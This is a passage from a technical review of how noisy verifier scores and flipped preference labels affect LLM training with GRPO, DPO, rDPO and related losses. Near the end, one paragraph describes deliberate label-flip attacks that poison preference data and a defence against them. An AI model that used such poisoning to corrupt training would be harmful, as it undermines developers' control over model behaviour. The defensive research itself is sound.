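Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO would then behave over a whole training run. In their simplest model, the system gives either a right or a wrong answer, and the probability $q$ of a wrong one changes at the rate

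$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{a-b}{\sigma(q)}\,q^2(1-q)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma(q)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy scores. Everything except $a-b$ is positive, so its sign alone decides whether $q$ falls to 0 or rises to 1. On this account, noise affects the rate of learning but not its fate, provided $a$ is greater than $b$.

The slowdown can be large near the end of training. With no false failures, $q$ eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, but if the evaluator fails some correct runs, the rate drops to $1/t$. Halving the remaining errors then requires doubling the total number of updates, instead of multiplying it by about 1.4. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the system almost always solves. False failures keep the scores on those questions varying, which removes the extra weight.

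To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the scores. Accuracy rose when $a-b$ was positive and fell when it was negative. According to Gupta and Joshi, clean scores gave an accuracy of 20.8%. With $a-b$ at 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false failures and 14.6% when most were false passes. The experiment supports the threshold, but training lasted only two passes through the data, so it does not show that training with noisy scores eventually matches training with clean ones.

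The formula may explain why false passes do more harm than false failures. Early in training most answers are wrong, so false passes raise the standard deviation of the scores, which GRPO divides by. Suppose a fifth of the answers are right. If 60% of right answers fail and 10% of wrong ones pass, the ratio $(a-b)/\sigma$ is 0.82. Swapping the two error rates lowers it to 0.63.

A KL penalty can make the accuracy lost to noisy scores permanent. The best policy under the penalty multiplies a right answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$ with clean scores, but only by $e^{(a-b)/\beta}$ with noisy ones. If the reference model is right 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy is right 45% of the time with clean scores and 35% with noisy ones. Longer training would not raise the 35% to 45%, but a smaller $\beta$ would.

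### How noisy real evaluators are

Program checkers that compare answers with a key mostly err by failing right answers, which is the less harmful mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that one such checker failed 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A language-model judge failed 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. The value of $a-b$ is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge, both well above the threshold. The judge is a much worse choice for filtered fine-tuning, because if one answer in ten were right, only 22% of the answers it kept would be right.

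Unlike answer checkers, unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong solutions. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, passed 15.3% of a model's samples that a larger set of tests rejected. Inspection suggested that only about half of those samples were wrong and that the larger set had rejected the others by mistake.

Developers who know the error rates can undo the errors' average effect by replacing each noisy score with $(\tilde{s}-b)/(a-b)$. For the evaluator above, a pass becomes 1.125 and a fail becomes −0.125, so right runs average 1 and wrong runs average 0. If the error rates are the same for every input, the correction only multiplies the expected gradient by 1.25, which a larger step size would also do. The correction helps more when the rates differ between inputs or when training includes a KL penalty, which the correction doesn't rescale.

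A related correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% in an experiment where whether the checker wrongly rejected a correct answer depended on the answer's format. With real evaluators, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from the same correction and up to 6.7 points on mathematics from a different method.

### Random flips and wrong answer keys

Several experiments suggest that reinforcement learning tolerates a lot of noise. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the scores of every run on 40% of their training questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained on clean scores. At 50% the model stopped learning, which matches the predicted threshold. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $a-b$ averages 0.4 and learning should only have slowed. In another study, independent errors lowered accuracy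 by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. That study used a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that the tolerance of noisy data has been overstated. They examined a dataset from earlier work in which every answer in the key was supposed to be wrong. The answers were a model's attempts that had been marked wrong, but 8 of the first 20 that Zhu and Kang checked were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had not recognised two forms of the same answer. Removing 16.4% of the dataset left 12,769 problems with keys that were almost certainly wrong.

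After GRPO training on these problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than after training with correct answer keys. It was about the same as when training rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the required format. When the keys were random numbers, accuracy fell below its level before this training.

With a wrong key, unlike a random flip, right answers never pass and one particular wrong answer always does, so $a-b$ is zero or negative for that question however often the system runs. The wrong answers in this dataset came from the model that Zhu and Kang trained, so the model already tended to write them. During training, its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, which suggests that it was repeating its old mistakes.

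Zhu and Kang tested five other algorithms, including Dr. GRPO and DAPO, with half the answer keys wrong, and none solved the problem. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys, and none improved on GRPO with the noisy keys by more than 2 points on every test. One method that corrects for false failures did not help, even when given the true noise rates. Its formula assumes that errors occur independently across runs.

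They also reviewed 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the corrected set gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the original set. This is the most useful result for developers because people made these errors during ordinary work.

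The two sides' results differ less than their conclusions. Reversing 40% of scores lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.8 points, and making half the answer keys wrong lowered it by a little over 3. Lv, Xie and colleagues compared their result with a starting accuracy of 4.8%, which makes the loss look small. Zhu and Kang's model gained only about 9 points from correct keys beyond what it gained from learning the format, so a similar loss is about a third of the benefit.

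After comparing all 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow training, wrong answer keys gradually reduce accuracy, and training stalls or collapses when the model can learn to trigger the errors. Their evidence is narrow in that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Rewards that should teach nothing

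A score that ignores the answer has $a-b = 0$, so on average it should not improve a model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME competition.

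One explanation is that clipping favours text the model already tends to write. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit on its ratio, but the lower limit stops some downward updates. Random rewards push the token's probability up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more of the downward pushes, so the token becomes more likely. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach both limits, so it doesn't get this advantage. Shao, Li and colleagues suggested that this bias strengthened Qwen's tendency to reason in code, which often leads it to the right answer.

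*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) accepts that clipping has this effect but argues that it brings out memorised answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If a right answer is already likely because the model has seen the problem, making likely text more likely raises accuracy without improving reasoning. On newly generated calculation problems, which the model cannot have memorised, random rewards gave no meaningful improvement.

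*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether clipping provides a useful learning signal. Gupta and Joshi's review includes a third explanation, that the bias is too small to matter and a strong model can improve under random rewards for other reasons. Its supporters cite gains in models outside the Qwen family, which memorisation by Qwen cannot explain.

The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so the cause remains unsettled. Developers can still check how much an evaluator contributes by training a second copy of the system on random scores. If the second copy improves almost as much as the first, the evaluator's scores probably contributed little to the improvement. This comparison is more reliable with tests written after the model's training data was collected.

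### Errors in preference labels

*ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-tolerant version of DPO, cites studies that found noise in 20–40% of preferences from both people and language models. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range for pairs that may be corrupted or inconsistent. These figures include careless mistakes, near-ties and real differences in taste. If reasonable people split 60 to 40 over two answers, the minority has not made a mistake, and the Bradley–Terry model allows for such a split.

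Random reversals of preference labels distort the recorded split between answers. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and a recording fault reverses 10% of the choices. Answer 1 then wins only 82% of the comparisons in the data, and with enough labels DPO learns 82%. *ROPO* cites a result that a 10-point increase in the noise rate may cut a DPO-trained model's win rate by 30%.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

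Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss that removes this distortion when developers know the flip rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that a recorded preference is reversed. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to PPO's clipping limit.) Let $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ be the DPO loss for the recorded order and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ the loss for the opposite order. Robust DPO, or rDPO, minimises

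$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To see why it works, average over the two ways of recording a pair. The true order appears with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the reversed order with probability $\varepsilon$. The terms for the wrong order cancel, and the true order's loss is left with the coefficient

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon} = 1.$$

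The average is therefore exactly the DPO loss on clean labels. In the example with the faulty recording, rDPO recovers the true 90%.

The correction becomes unstable as the flip rate approaches one half, because the denominator approaches zero.

| Flip rate | Coefficient of recorded order | Coefficient of opposite order | Data needed relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
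| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 25 times |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 | 2,500 times |

The last column is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which Chowdhury and colleagues derive for a simplified kind of policy. When $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the labels contain no information, so no correction can help.

Label smoothing, an older remedy that researchers call conservative DPO or cDPO, adds the loss for the opposite order instead of subtracting it:

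$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w).$$

Smoothing treats every label as less certain, but it does not correct for flipped labels. In the recording example, it lowers the learned preference from 82% to about 76%, further from the true 90%. As $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, smoothing trains the model to treat both outputs as equally good, while the factor by which rDPO multiplies its updates grows without limit.

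Smoothing does have an advantage over rDPO when each pair has only one label. It stops widening the margin once the model gives the recorded order a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, which is a margin of 22 when $\varepsilon = \beta = 0.1$. rDPO gives each pair DPO's weight plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At a 40% flip rate this weight is at least 2, however wide the margin, so a model that can fit each pair separately will keep widening the margin even on pairs whose labels are reversed. The cancellation in the proof depends on averaging errors over many labels.

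Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 preference pairs and reversed the labels of 40% at random. DPO scored 0.99 when trained on the original labels. With the reversed labels included, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, smoothed DPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99. The test suited rDPO because the errors were random, the researchers knew the error rate, and the preferences depended on one simple quality.

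Smoothing has another weakness when developers know how certain each individual label is. If a pair is an even tie and the model currently prefers the first output, smoothing pushes the second output up and the first one down until they are balanced. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead multiplies the margin by $2\hat{p}-1$, where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that the first output is better:

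$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(2\hat{p}-1)\,m_\theta\big).$$

A tie then has no effect on training, and a 55% preference has very little. Score-DPO similarly gives less influence to pairs with close scores. This method requires an estimate of $\hat{p}$ for each pair, which developers can get by asking several judges.

### Estimating the flips pair by pair

People are more likely to misjudge long or similar answers, so a single flip rate cannot represent real labeling errors. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to the recorded label, and as the model improves, this group comes to include many pairs with reversed labels. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore use the model's ranking as evidence of whether a label is right.

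RE-PO combines this ranking with an estimate of each annotator's reliability. If the model gives the recorded order a probability $p$ and the annotator is right with probability $r$, the chance that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)(1-r)}.$$

For an annotator who is right 80% of the time, $w$ is 0.80 if the model gives both orders equal probability, 0.97 if it gives the recorded order a probability of 0.9, and 0.31 if that probability is 0.1. The method then trains on the recorded order with weight $w$ and on the opposite order with weight $1-w$. It updates each annotator's reliability to the average $w$ of that person's labels and repeats. The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, by up to 7.0 points when applied to four preference losses, including DPO and IPO.

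Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate the probability that each pair's label was flipped, using features such as the length of the answers and how predictable their text is. Their method, FA-DPO, ignores a pair when this probability is one half and can reverse the direction of training when it is higher. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on UltraFeedback preferences, with some labels reversed depending on the content. The figures below are the percentages of clean test pairs that each trained model ranked correctly.

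| Pairs reversed | DPO | Smoothed DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |

At a 40% flip rate, rDPO fell below plain DPO, so a correction for random flips can do harm when the flips are not random. FA-DPO's lead probably overstates its value on real data, because the researchers flipped a pair whenever a formula based on its features passed a threshold, which made the flips much easier to predict than human mistakes. Without added flips, FA-DPO's written answers won no more often than DPO's (66.9% against 67.0%).

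Neither method has a separate category for ties, pairs in which neither answer is better, although ties make up about half the data in the noisy evaluator example. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds this category. It compares each pair's margin with recent margins to set three weights, for a correct label, a reversed label and a tie. The tie part of the loss pulls the margin back towards zero.

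The preference labels were reversed in between 5% and 30% of the training pairs for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels.

| Pairs reversed | rDPO | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.4 | 46.9 | 55.6 | 66.9 |
| 10% | 46.9 | 48.1 | 55.0 | 65.6 |
| 20% | 35.0 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 71.3 |
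| 30% | 26.9 | 38.8 | 56.9 | 61.9 |

The test has only 80 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, which makes the lead over ROPO uncertain at the higher noise rates. The ranking also depends on the setting. RE-PO did well in its own paper but poorly here. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, rDPO had a mean win rate of 55.5%, second to PLC-DPO's 60.5%.

The evidence for the tie category is more distinctive. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose scores were equal, PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on the same data 68.5% of the time, compared with 51.6% for RE-PO. On human preferences, however, the method detected ties much less clearly than it did these artificial ones. Its average tie weight was 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called ties and 0.081 for pairs on which the annotators agreed.

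With any method of this kind, a model that ranks a pair wrongly early in training may treat a correct label as reversed and then train itself further in the wrong direction. PLC-DPO therefore begins with ordinary DPO and makes only corrections that have fairly high confidence. Without these two safeguards, its average win rate on four tests fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly below the rate without any corrections.

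Deliberately reversed labels can do more damage than the same number of random mistakes, because an attacker can choose the pairs that matter most. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend against this by removing or down-weighting the pairs whose reversal would change training the most, without trying to identify which labels were altered. This defence has a drawback even when nobody has tampered with the data, because the model would learn the most from those same pairs if they were correctly labelled.

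## Experiments that compare the losses on the same data

To compare two losses fairly, researchers have to train copies of the same model on the same inputs, score the runs with the same evaluator, and give each loss the same number of sampled runs and the same tuning effort. Few studies do all of this. Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field still lacked a systematic comparison of supervised and reinforcement learning.

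The losses are hard to compare on the same data partly because they use runs differently. Filtered fine-tuning may train on its kept runs eight times, while GRPO often uses each run once, including failed ones. Two methods with the same number of runs can therefore make different numbers of updates. DPO and PPO can learn from the same preference pairs, but PPO also generates new responses during training, so the two methods share only their starting data.

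Tuning can decide which loss performs better. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports results for CodeLlama-34B trained on APPS, a set of programming problems. When trained using PPO with a small batch size, the model solved 18.0% of the introductory problems within five attempts. Normalised advantages, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model raised this to 44.4%. The model solved 34.2% when trained using DPO on newly sampled pairs, so DPO would have looked much better than PPO if the researchers had tested only the first PPO setting.

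Simple mistakes can also bias a comparison. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a planned limit of 1,024 tokens would have removed every training answer from the supervised loss. If nobody had noticed, the error would have looked like an advantage for GRPO.

### GRPO and filtered fine-tuning on counting problems

Chaudhry controlled most of these factors in a study of computer-generated counting problems. In a typical problem, the model takes the whole numbers from 3 to 51, keeps the multiples of 8, squares them, reverses the digits of each result and reports the median. The answer is 652, and a program can check it exactly.

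The experiment used filtered fine-tuning and GRPO to train adapters for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three sets of problems. One set had 100 easy problems, and another had a mix of 100 easy, medium and hard problems. The "curated" set kept only the 73 mixed problems that the untrained model had solved in some, but not all, of eight attempts. Each of the six combinations of loss and problem set, or arms, had three random seeds. Filtered fine-tuning got 27 trial runs for tuning, while GRPO used a single recipe from an earlier paper, so any lead GRPO had is unlikely to come from poor tuning of the supervised side.

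The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems when the model always chooses its most probable next token. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The model solved 29% of these before training, 23% to 30% after filtered fine-tuning, and 41% to 58% after GRPO.

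Before training, Chaudhry pre-registered the main comparisons, the expected results and a rule for what would count as an effect. The rule required a difference to exceed twice the spread between seeds and to have the same sign on a second test with longer problems. All three of GRPO's leads met it.

Chaudhry correctly predicted that mixed problems would help filtered fine-tuning more than easy ones, and the difference was 3.7 points. He also expected the curated set to recover most of GRPO's lead. GRPO does not learn from problems on which all its runs get the same score, and this alone might have explained its lead. But filtered fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower on the curated set than on the full mixed set.

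Chaudhry added the comparisons on easy and mixed problems after seeing the test results. They are still useful because each loss had 19,200 sampled answers in both, whereas on the curated set GRPO had 19,200 and filtered fine-tuning had 14,016. GRPO's leads are similar in size in all three comparisons, so the extra answers probably do not explain its 10.9-point lead on the curated set.

Two further GRPO runs on the mixed problems tested whether the scores had to be correct. Accuracy fell to 47.7% with random scores and to 63.7% with a reward for stating any final answer in the right format, both below the untrained model. Shao, Li and colleagues, by contrast, found a large gain from random scores with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chaudhry made only one update per batch, so clipping could not favour text that was already likely. The result fits the explanation that clipping caused the earlier gain, although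 the model and the task were also different.

The format reward did help when the model sampled its words at random, as it does in training. It raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than any single round of filtered fine-tuning (51.2% to 54.4%). Much of what filtered fine-tuning taught the model may therefore have been to finish with a clear answer.

In a later experiment, Chaudhry ran three rounds of filtered fine-tuning on the curated problems, each using answers from the latest model. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. The estimate is rough because the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.2 to 6.2 points, and testing the same model on a different machine could change accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The repeated version also trained on more examples. The remaining 7.7 points could come from learning from failures, from taking new samples 300 times instead of three,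 from a larger learning rate or from the extra answers.

GRPO's answers were longer, and any answer that reached 4,352 tokens was cut off and scored zero. Even if every cut-off answer from filtered fine-tuning had been right and every one from GRPO wrong, GRPO would still have led by at least 6 points on the main test. On the test with longer problems, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers, so Chaudhry draws no conclusions from that test. The study covers one artificial task and one small model.

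### Studies in which filtered fine-tuning comes close to GRPO

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues found a much smaller gap. In each round, they drew 1,024 problems from a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems and sampled four answers to each from the current model. They tuned every method. The figures are average accuracies on three mathematics tests.

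| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| The same with PPO's ratio and clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain filtered fine-tuning was 4.0 and 2.5 points behind GRPO. Adding PPO's ratio and clipping almost closed the gap. This supervised version learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, but GRPO then overtook it. The supervised version's answers had lost variety more quickly, which left it less to learn from. When Xiong and colleagues loosened the upper clipping limit for the Llama model, as *DAPO* does, its answers stayed more varied and it learned better in the later rounds.

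They also found that training on failed runs can hurt performance. Their version of REINFORCE gave passing runs a weight of +1 and failing runs −1, with no baseline, so when all four runs on a problem failed, training lowered the probability of everything the model had written. Dropping the problems on which all four runs passed or all four failed raised the Llama model's average from 24.2% to 28.5%, matching GRPO, which ignores such problems automatically.

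Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO amounts to filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples. But their main version raises the log-probability of passing runs and lowers that of failing runs with equal weight. A loss that penalises failures is closer to REINFORCE with a baseline than to imitation, so its similarity to GRPO is weak evidence about supervised losses. Their version that trains only on passing runs is the better test. In the Countdown task, a model must reach a target number by writing a calculation with a given set of numbers.

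| Model | Test | GRPO | Passing runs only | Passing and failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Countdown | 37.7 | 44.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 71.4 | 53.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Countdown | 56.0 | 56.9 | 54.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 78.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 84.6 | 82.0 | 83.5 |

On GSM8K, training on passing runs alone scored about 3 points lower than GRPO. On Countdown, it scored higher than GRPO with one model, about the same with another and 18 points lower with the third. Training with a supervised loss therefore does not always match GRPO, even on fresh samples.

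Several differences in design could explain why Chaudhry's gap was larger than Xiong and colleagues'. Chaudhry's main supervised arms used old samples, at most 100 problems and several passes over the same answers, which makes memorisation more likely. The number of examples per problem also rose with the success rate, up to 192 for an easy problem, while Xiong and colleagues sampled only four answers per problem in each round. Repeated sampling closed part of Chaudhry's gap, which supports the first explanation. Chaudhry did not run filtered fine-tuning on the counting task with new samples at every step, which would be needed to separate the remaining explanations.

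Supervised fine-tuning can also outperform reinforcement learning. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026), a model answered questions about videos of moving objects. Over three seeds, supervised fine-tuning reached 71.3% and GRPO 67.4%, up from 60.7% before training. GRPO also trailed by 7.9 and 4.1 points on two other video tests, but the marking program could not read up to a tenth of its answers there because of their format. The gap nearly vanished on questions for which both models gave readable answers, so much of it came from format rather than skill.

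### DPO and PPO with the same preferences

Early comparisons mostly favoured PPO. The 2024 study of APPS used GPT-4 to compare general-dialogue answers from versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with PPO and DPO. PPO's answers won 42% of the comparisons and DPO's won 30%, with the rest tied. When the DPO version was trained on new pairs labelled by a reward model, PPO's lead narrowed to 36% against 28%.

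The differences were larger on programming, where tests could score programs almost without error. On CodeContests, a set of harder problems, CodeLlama-34B solved 15.2% after supervised training and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs, it solved none and wrote meaningless fragments. With repeated rounds of DPO, it solved 3.2%. The researchers blame the mismatch between the dataset's programs and the model's own. Likelihood displacement may also have contributed, since correct and incorrect programs can be almost identical.

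Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on five preference datasets, using the same pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. PPO had a higher average score with every dataset, but by only 0.7 points overall. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

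PPO differs from DPO in both its loss and its source of text, so these studies do not show which difference helped. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the loss fixed. They used IPO to train some models on recorded pairs and others on new pairs, generated by the current model and ranked by a preference model trained on the recorded pairs. They compared the models at equal KL divergence from the starting point, because a model that has moved further may have over-optimised.

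On all four datasets, models trained on new pairs reached a higher peak and generally did better at a given divergence. The researchers tried many settings for recorded pairs and only one for new pairs, which makes the result more convincing. Swamy and colleagues found a similar advantage for new pairs with DPO.

Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither wider coverage nor higher quality in the recorded answers accounted for it, and larger models did not remove it. Models trained on recorded pairs were better at recognising the preferred answer but wrote worse answers. Collecting the pairs from a model close to the starting model did help. For a compound system, this suggests that recorded runs are most useful when they come from the system that developers are about to train.

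Newer results depend more on the task. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments with the Qwen model, repeated DPO averaged 48.8%, 7.5 points below GRPO, although DPO ran on different software. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports the opposite order for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained to answer from a supplied passage even when it contradicted what they had learned before. GRPO helped a little, supervised training moderately and DPO most. DPO's scores were close to perfect, but the test matched its training data, which gave it an advantage. Each DPO training pair also contrasts an answer from the passage with one from memory, which directly targets the habit to be changed, while GRPO relies on the model happening to produce both kinds of answer.

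### Forgetting earlier skills

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less of what it could already do than supervised fine-tuning does, at similar performance on the new task. In their experiments, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. Reinforcement learning samples from the current model, which favours solutions close to its existing behaviour, while supervised examples can train it towards behaviour far from its own.

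Filtered fine-tuning falls between these cases, because its examples come from the model itself. Xiong and colleagues found that, early in training, their clipped version of this method moved away from the starting model faster than GRPO did. If divergence predicts forgetting, the clipped version may also have forgotten more at that stage, but they tested only mathematics.

In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO raised the coding score above the starting model's 45.1 with all five datasets, while DPO lowered it with three, to as little as 39.0. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Both drops are partly due to the data, since the voters seem to have preferred more toxic answers.

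In another experiment, the better loss differed between model sizes. Samineni and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and tested it on MATH-500. GRPO lowered accuracy from 40.8% to 34.0%, while supervised training on passing runs alone raised it to 48.6%. With the 1-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better than the supervised loss on the same test.

DPO does not always cause much forgetting. Tajwar and colleagues trained a model on text games with a supervised loss, then with DPO plus a supervised term, at low learning rates. No score fell by more than 0.7 points on six standard tests, which included tests of general knowledge and instruction following. They did not train the same model with reinforcement learning for comparison.

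### More reliable answers or more solvable problems

A model may score higher on one attempt because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these by giving the model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued from such tests that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable.

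Chaudhry's results agree. With random sampling, GRPO raised accuracy on a single attempt from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. With 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%. But this test could hardly show new abilities, because the untrained model had failed to solve only two problems.

In programming experiments from 2024, a supervised model solved 12.0% of the problems in one CodeContests set at least once in 1,000 attempts, and PPO raised this to 21.4%. Judging from the percentages, the supervised model solved 14 of the 117 problems and PPO solved 25. Poorly tuned PPO reduced the share to 7.7%, so the same family of loss increased or decreased the number of problems solved depending on its settings.

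Even this gain does not prove that the model acquired a new ability. A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of being solved at least once in 1,000. If training makes success 20 times as likely on each attempt, that chance rises to 86%. The problem then looks newly solvable, although the model could already solve it very rarely before training. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how often a model must solve a problem to count as able to solve it.

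According to Chaudhry, a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcing only correct answers improved results when a model had one attempt at each problem, but reduced the number of problems it solved when it had many. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* usually increased the number solved with many attempts.

DPO seems to improve reliability too. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares supervised training alone with supervised training followed by DPO, using models whose logical reasoning a solver program can check. At 4 billion parameters, the two models solved 7,213 of the same problems, only the DPO model solved another 25, and only the supervised model solved another eight. At 27 billion parameters, DPO raised the share of answers that passed a full check by 4.6 percentage points, while the set of solved problems again barely changed.

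### Compute

Ivison and colleagues point out that DPO usually takes less computation than PPO, partly because the model does not have to generate responses during training.

Whether filtered fine-tuning saves GPU time depends on the settings. On Chaudhry's mixed problems, the final training took 7.0 GPU-hours, against 27.1 for GRPO. The 7.0 GPU-hours exclude the sampling of the answers and another 22.1 hours of trial runs for tuning. On the easy problems, filtered fine-tuning took longer than GRPO, 21.3 hours against 15.5, because it went through nearly 14,000 correct answers eight times.

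When a run involves many steps, sampling can take more compute than training. This was true of the games Tajwar and colleagues used, and they chose DPO partly because it let them collect runs on some machines and train on others. They expected reinforcement learning with fresh runs to do better, given more resources.

### Comparisons inside compound systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single models. Most wrote one answer per question, and a few worked with a solver or played a game over several turns. The few experiments on systems with several trained modules are narrower. MALT compared supervised training with supervised training plus DPO, and SysDPO compared joint DPO with separate DPO.

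*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO and GRPO in a two-part system. The planner, a 14-billion-parameter language model, turns an instruction, such as crafting an iron pickaxe, into a list of steps. A small neural network then carries out the steps in a simplified version of Minecraft. The researchers scored each plan by how often the network succeeded with it, and used these scores to train the planner.

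| Planner | Success rate | Instructions never completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.11 | 234 |
| GRPO | 0.18 | 175 |
| DPO | 0.21 | 166 |

Volovikova and colleagues suggest that DPO did better because it only requires the planner to rank plans for the same instruction, while the size of the scores varies between instructions. This explanation is doubtful because GRPO also compares plans for the same instruction and rescales their scores, which removes such differences in size. The researchers do not report GRPO's settings, which could explain the gap just as well. They also report no repeated training runs for this comparison, so a difference of 0.03 is weak evidence that DPO is better.

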